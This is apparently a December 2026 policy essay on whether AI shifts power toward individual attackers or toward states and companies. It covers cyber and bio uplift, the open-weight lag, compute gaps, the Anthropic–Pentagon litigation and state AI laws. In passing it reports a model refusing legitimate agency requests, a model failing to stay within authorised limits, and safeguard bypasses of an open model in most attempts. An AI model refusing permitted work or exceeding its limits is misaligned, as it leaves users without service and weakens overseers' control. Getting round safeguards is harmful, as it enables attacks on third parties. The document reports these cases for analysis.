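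AI companies took precautions before the trial had any results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that a beginner could make such a weapon, so their judgements are compatible with the trial.

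### Do experts or beginners gain more?

People who fear violence between peers worry about beginners because there are so many of them. AI may already be helping beginners a lot in hacking. The security company Forescout tested 50 models and said inexperienced attackers could use the best ones, which no longer needed complex instructions (Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*). Half of the models could turn a flaw into a working attack by themselves, whereas 93% of those it tested a year earlier had failed to produce one. But Forescout did not test beginners using the models, and it sells security products.

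Skilled hackers may still gain more from AI in total than beginners, because they can choose valuable targets, notice when the AI is wrong and run many operations at once. Beginners improve more relative to what they could do before, which was almost nothing. As models become able to complete whole attacks, the operator's skill should matter less, and open models that anyone can run are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

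In biology, AI probably helps experts more than beginners for now. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, while a beginner may follow bad advice for weeks. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it because it included no experts. If it is right, the most dangerous users are trained biologists, who are far fewer than people with internet access. Such experts do sometimes attack, though, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

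### Software can be patched, but people can't

Once a programmer has fixed a software flaw, a company can send the update to millions of computers within hours. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. The first people outside clinical trials received a Covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by historical standards. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and people needed boosters as the virus changed.

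This also affects which information is safe to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders, because flaws are hard to hide and programmers can fix them. An army has no similar reason to publish a map of its minefields. Publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous is more like publishing such a map, because attackers could use the method at once and defenders could not protect everyone by sending out an update, as they can with software.

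In cyberspace, attackers probably have the advantage wherever organisations are slow to install fixes, and the growing use of known flaws suggests that AI is increasing that advantage. Defenders who can pay for constant testing and quick repairs have a better longer-term outlook. Most victims can restore their data and carry on, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid can still kill people.

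Biology has no equivalent of the last row of the software table, where defenders have found every flaw, because they can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen someone might design. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

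Controls on the AI itself may not last. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data from the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Defences that work against many diseases at once, such as Buterin's air filters, come closest to covering every disease an attacker might choose. They would have to be installed before an attack, and a government that waited for a trial to prove that AI helps beginners might have very little time left to do so.

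## How wide the capability gap is and whether it is growing

The further the leading AI companies are ahead of everyone else, the longer defenders have to prepare for a new kind of attack, which is why people who fear terrorists want a long lead. People who fear rulers want the lead to be short. Nobody has measured the whole gap, but there are good figures for how far open models trail closed ones, and rougher figures for price, computing power and access.

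### How many months behind

The open-weight lag is how long the best open models trail the best closed ones. Researchers calculate it by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. On that index the average lag was about three months, or 7 points, between 2023 and October 2025. Since January 2026 it has been four months, or 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

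Other estimates are longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the lag has stayed at about six months for several years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

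In June, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka reported a lag of 93 days for the same date on a related index. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) didn't trust his own forecast. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had held nearly steady at just under five months.

A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached the same score, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The size of the gap also depends on the index. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 92% of the score of the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2 (337 against 368). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions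 are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it has only 72% on another index from the same company (47 against 65).

For violence, the lag in hacking matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short hacking tasks, but in a simulated attack on a whole company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

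Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed a similar pattern. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 longer attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Open models seem to be closer to the leading models at exploiting a single weakness than at carrying out a whole attack. That may be why estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The US standards agency NIST puts it at about four months, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, puts it at six or seven.

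The lag could grow. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese companies, which make most of the best open models, may fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to them, and American companies have made it harder to train new models on their models' answers. Some evidence points the other way. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

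### How a steady lag can mean a growing lead

Suppose the leaders' capability doubles every *D* months, and everyone else reaches each level *L* months later. The leaders' capability doubles *L*/*D* times in those *L* months, so at any moment they are ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time closer to four months. The table combines those two doubling times with Epoch AI's two lags.

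| Lag | Doubling time | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 1.35 times |
| 4 months | 7 months | 1.49 times |
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.68 times |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |

The lag grew by only one month between the first row and the last, but the leaders' advantage rose from 35% to 100%, mostly because progress sped up. Verdon's near equilibrium of capabilities would therefore require open models to catch up sooner and sooner. If the lag reached nine months while capability doubled every four, the leaders would be almost five times as capable as open models.

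These figures mix two measures. The lag comes from an index of many tests, and the doubling time comes from the length of tasks models can complete. Doing tasks that are twice as long also doesn't make a model twice as powerful. If an attack takes an expert three hours, a model that can manage four-hour tasks may be able to carry it out, while one limited to two-hour tasks may be of little use. If the attack takes 20 hours, neither can do it alone.

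AISI has measured both how quickly AI hacking ability doubles and how many months open models lag behind the leaders. The eight-month doubling time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the 2025 lag of six to ten months imply that the leaders are 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as open models. AISI's newer doubling time of 4.7 months and lag of four to seven months give a range of 1.8 to 2.8. The lag has shortened, but the estimated gap in ability has not shrunk. The ranges overlap too much to prove that it has widened.

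The firm Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, the leading models can complete tasks about twice as long as open models can. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has hardly changed, at 8 points in 2026 compared with 7 before.

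### Old capabilities get cheap while new ones get expensive

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test. In AISI's hacking tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could buy 11 attempts with either Opus model or 840 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but on the short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

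Real attacks are also becoming affordable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Joining the leaders is becoming more expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take it past $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a run costs 14 times as much after three years. The abilities available to almost everyone are still improving, because last year's models become affordable, but fewer organisations can pay to develop more advanced ones. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, someone with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it in the way that a leading company can.

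### A data centre and a gaming computer

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so at full power the data centre would use as much electricity as almost 800,000 homes, or roughly as much as Estonia.

By the Financial Times's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before and more than 15 times Estonia's annual output. Most of that was for data centres and the chips inside them. Spending $1 billion on AI hardware in a year would be a very large investment for a small state, but those four companies planned to invest more than that every day, on average.

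A household can run some AI, but rarely the best open models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to four bits each, they fill 160 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming graphics card has 32. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models from no more than a year earlier. In November 2026, two of the better small models scored 20 on the index where Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47, so the open-weight lag mostly describes what a well-equipped company can run, rather than a household. A private person can rent a bigger machine by the hour, but the rental company can refuse to serve her.

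Large states also differ in capability. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's next AI chip, which can do 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, with an Nvidia chip that can do up to 50 quadrillion. The Nvidia chip has only twice as much memory, so it won't be 25 times as fast at everything. China can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can manufacture enough. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes the head of a security company as saying US companies have the most chips and data "so far".

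### One copy and a million copies

Equal access to a model doesn't give a dissident equal power when her government can run a million copies of it and let each one work for longer. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit on each task from two million to ten million tokens (the short pieces of words it reads and writes), the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. On this measure, which doubles every 5.7 months, five times as much computation was worth about ten months of progress, more than the entire lag of open-weight models behind the frontier.

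More copies also mean more attempts. If a single attempt to break into a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a hacker who can afford 100 attempts has a 1% chance of getting in, while a government that can afford 100,000 is almost certain to get in. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the government's real advantage would be smaller.

More copies of an AI can't speed up every part of a research project. If a project needs a million hours of work and all of it can happen in parallel, a million copies can finish it in an hour. But if 1% of the work has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the last, the project takes at least 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, however many copies there are.

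Watching a population needs almost no such sequence. If a copy needs one minute to read everything one person wrote that day, it can cover 1,440 people, and about 7,000 copies can cover a country of ten million. A citizen with one copy could in principle watch 1,440 officials, but she has no access to their messages. Someone looking for a single flaw in a hospital's software may need only one copy and enough time. A large advantage in computing power therefore makes citizens easier to control but does little to protect them from one another.

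### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't sell it (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

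In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI gave paying customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and kept the full abilities for a small group of testers. Both companies now require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws.

Governments can also limit access. In June, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Businesses that relied on the model lost access to it, and most of them had no say in the decision.

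The head start from these restrictions was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so benefits from showing that open models are dangerous, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

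Z.ai responded to the case for restriction by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need these tools and shouldn't depend on a few closed companies for them (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). The volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, for example, are less likely than a large bank to be among a company's trusted partners.

Some people doubt that the withheld models gave their users much of an advantage. Axios wrote in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform the model in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, but if its claim is right, people without access to Mythos were at less of a disadvantage than the restrictions suggest.

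Lags measured between public releases leave out the time when only the developer can use a model, as Raschka points out. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. In October the company published 722 mathematics papers by a model it hadn't released. If a developer uses a model for two months before selling it, and open models match it four months after that, the full lag is six months. With a four-month doubling time, the leader's advantage rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.8.

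### AI that does AI research

The argument for a runaway lead depends on AI taking over AI research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported how far that has gone. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. The company had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems in May. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

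Each company measured its own work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. People had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's intern completed successfully.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up very much. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, they would complete about 1.35 projects in the time one takes now. That is far below the tenfold speedup that would turn a six-month lead into five years of progress. The estimate could be too high, because supervising Claude takes time, or too low, because AI may also help people with the other 74% and try experiments they would never have had time for.

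Evidence from outside the AI companies doesn't show a runaway lead so far. Epoch AI's index of the best models has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, without a clear acceleration in 2026. In early September, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that the main obstacle was no longer writing code but judging which results are worth having.

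Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Rivals can use such models to speed up their own research, which would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. But a runaway lead would begin with a model its developer kept private, and the measured lag of open-weight models would not reflect it until someone released a model that good.

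## Whether governments and AI companies check each other or combine

The companies and governments at the top might form the cartel Verdon fears, but they also compete and quarrel. If each stops the others from abusing their power, everyone else may be safer than the gap in power suggests. The clearest test so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

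### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the department use it for offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

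In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. For example, US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine many such purchases into a detailed record of someone's life.

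On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal.

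Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full penalties would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least 20 times as much. Anthropic could afford to lose the department as a customer, but a government can do much more damage to a company by ordering its other suppliers to stop doing business with that company.

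### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the government's actions in March while she heard the case, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
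| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but she saw no evidence that the company would sabotage Claude. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before installing it.

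The D.C. Circuit majority looked further ahead, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't keep using old ones forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they didn't matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had given that episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

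Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

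So at the start of December, Anthropic was still shut out of the department's supply chain. Lin's order continued to protect the company's business with other agencies and with contractors whose work is unrelated to the military.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks an army can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the company's limits. If that is accurate,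 an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company's permission.

But Anthropic controlled only its own product. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said there were many. Lin also agreed that the department could buy its AI from any company it liked. A refusal becomes a veto only when nobody else can supply something good enough, as when Weber's lord depended on followers who owned their weapons. That risk supports Forethought's recommendation that the army have several suppliers much more than it supports punishing one of them.

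Others see a company's refusal as one of the few checks that will remain if machines replace soldiers who might disobey. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Henderson worried about whichever company replaced Anthropic, because it would know that refusing the Secretary's demands could get it labelled a national security threat.

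Companies' ability to refuse is a weaker check on government than it looks, because the government needs only one willing supplier. A single refusal can stop a president who needs 100 officers to carry out an order, but a president who needs an AI model can go ahead if any supplier agrees. If each supplier has an independent 80% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, a government with one possible supplier fails 80% of the time, while a government with four fails only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If punishing one company lowers the other three's chance of refusing to 50% each, the chance that all four refuse falls to 10% (0.8 × 0.5³). Competition makes the government less dependent on any one company, which can leave citizens less protected from government abuse.

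The department found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

OpenAI's contracts have limits as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts rule out use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". If these terms bind the department, it accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for demanding, but they add little if they only restate what the law already forbids. Amodei took the latter view in a leaked memo, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was criticising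 a competitor that had just taken his customer.

Verdon distrusts both governments and AI companies, and calls for a separation of AI and state. Anthropic and the government were closer than their lawsuits made them seem. In April, while they were fighting in court, Anthropic was briefing officials on Mythos, and news reports that Lin cites said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to use it.

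Companies can also gain influence over the military by helping it. In September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises on future weapons. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company makes one of the models the department was testing, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy. In November a judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the government to preserve its records (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)). The organisation running the project says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts.

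People who fear both sides would rather have a legislature decide what the army may do with AI, since a law would bind the department and every supplier. Meanwhile, the lawsuit has at least let more people see the emails in which a company and a government negotiated over mass surveillance.

### Is there a cartel?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January to review whether the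 company is keeping to the Accord.

These promises limit the companies a little, if they keep them. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes false accounts. None of the commitments CNA lists restricts what the government may do with AI. They also don't stop start-ups from competing, so there is little evidence that the Accord protects its signatories from rivals, except by giving them regular meetings with the officials who may write later rules.

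The December meeting also shows how companies and officials could come to take the same public position. They jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That view may be true, but both groups had reasons to reassure people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is a more conventional check. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation can force companies to hand over documents, and it doesn't obviously protect them from new competitors. It can also lead to a lawsuit, but this inquiry may not lead to a successful case. The commission is also less independent than it was, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. A president could use an inquiry to punish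 a critic, and Lin found that this administration had already used another power that way.

The proposals to slow down look most like a cartel. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress with each other, and for global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace frontier development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators.

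Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on who has to slow down. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If the leader halves its pace for a year and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up. If both halve their pace, the leader stays ahead, and the rival needs a year, rather than six months, to reach the point where the leader is today. An agreement among the leaders alone would help their competitors catch up, while one that bound the whole industry would preserve their lead.

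No such agreement exists yet. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The companies would probably need the government's permission, which would bring them closer to the partnership Verdon fears. By contrast, the evaluators restrict only the companies that admit them.

OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, it backs federal testing of advanced models, and in October it told California's governor that it supported annual independent audits. Such rules would limit OpenAI but could hurt smaller rivals more. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million. A rule that covered only the largest developers would avoid most of this problem,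 so the risk of a cartel depends more on the rule's details than on who asked for it.

Who does the testing also matters. The federal government currently tests models through the NSA, on a voluntary basis. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos itself, so the agency that looks for dangerous abilities may also have a use for them.

Some checks on AI companies come from state governments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. A state that doesn't depend on OpenAI for weapons may find it easier to sue the company than the federal government would.

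In 2026, AI companies took one another's contracts, disagreed about slowing down and fought the government in court, so the record doesn't show a working cartel. It also doesn't show that this rivalry reliably protects citizens, because the main dispute over surveillance ended, for now, with the objecting company shut out.

### Rivalry between states

Competition between states can weaken the checks inside each of them. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges noted that a suspension would make the military keep an unwanted AI supplier "in the middle of a significant ongoing military conflict" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). The United States was using AI in its war with Iran, although the military said that people made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026)).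 Courts have often deferred to governments in wartime, and that deference could become permanent if competition over AI came to feel like an unending emergency.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The channel could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war, for example if an AI agent attacked a power grid without orders. It doesn't limit what either government may build or how it may treat its own people. The two governments could use the talks to keep powerful AI from everyone else, as Felix hopes, but nothing they have announced goes that far, and they seem too suspicious of each other to do it. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, warned in November that the United States should consider what information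 it could expect in return for what it shared.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier AI company and take no part in these talks. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June, businesses abroad could do little. Allies are in a better position, and OpenAI lists partnerships on cyber defence with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But these partners still depend on the goodwill of both the company and the US government.

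Open models give these countries some protection, because nobody can withdraw a model once a country has downloaded it. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so a country that builds on them still relies on China for the next version. A few countries have leverage of their own. The leading AI companies need ASML's machines from the Netherlands and TSMC's chips from Taiwan, while countries like Kenya and Peru have nothing comparable to withhold.

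People in these countries are also less protected by the limits that companies have fought for. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance "of Americans", and OpenAI's ban covers "domestic" surveillance. Their limits on autonomous weapons could protect people anywhere, but neither company's surveillance limit would stop the US government from using AI to watch a foreign population. Those people can't vote in American elections and would struggle to challenge the surveillance in an American court.

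## What each view implies for regulation and access

Unlike the limits in AI companies' contracts, laws could bind every supplier and the government too, but people who fear anarchy and people who fear concentrated power want different laws. These are the main instruments:

| Instrument | Violence it reduces | Violence it may worsen | Who tends to favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Top-down | Peer-to-peer | People who expect openness to spread power |
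| Licensing and non-proliferation | Peer-to-peer | Top-down | People who fear anarchy |
| Staged access | Peer-to-peer | Top-down, if the same few always go first | People who fear anarchy, and several AI companies |
| Audits and transparency | Both | Top-down, if one body controls the auditors | Both sides |
| Liability | Peer-to-peer, mainly through carelessness | Top-down, if only rich companies can bear it | Verdon and Buterin, in different forms |
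| Competition policy | Top-down, by companies | Peer-to-peer, if rivals cut corners | People who fear concentrated power |
| Public computing power | Top-down, by companies | Peer-to-peer, if nobody screens users | People who fear concentrated power |
| Access for legislatures, courts and auditors | Top-down | Very little | People who expect AI to favour incumbents |

### The laws in December 2026

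Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have moved first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. California's earlier frontier law uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors.

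| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, plus risk assessments for the most capable models | Since August 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits from January 2028 |
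| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who want its approval | Criteria for approving auditors | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence | From January 2029 |

The New York and Illinois laws mainly address violence between peers and AI that escapes control. They define a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A chief executive's use of obedient AI to seize a government would probably fall outside this definition, because the AI would be supervised and under control.

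Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. An American state has little power to regulate the US army anyway, so only Congress could fill that gap. The EU AI Act also leaves out military and national security uses. Someone who mainly fears top-down violence could reasonably complain that lawmakers have regulated the companies but exempted the best-armed actors.

Congress may soon change the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws survive. The Democrats won both chambers that month, but it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy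 Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

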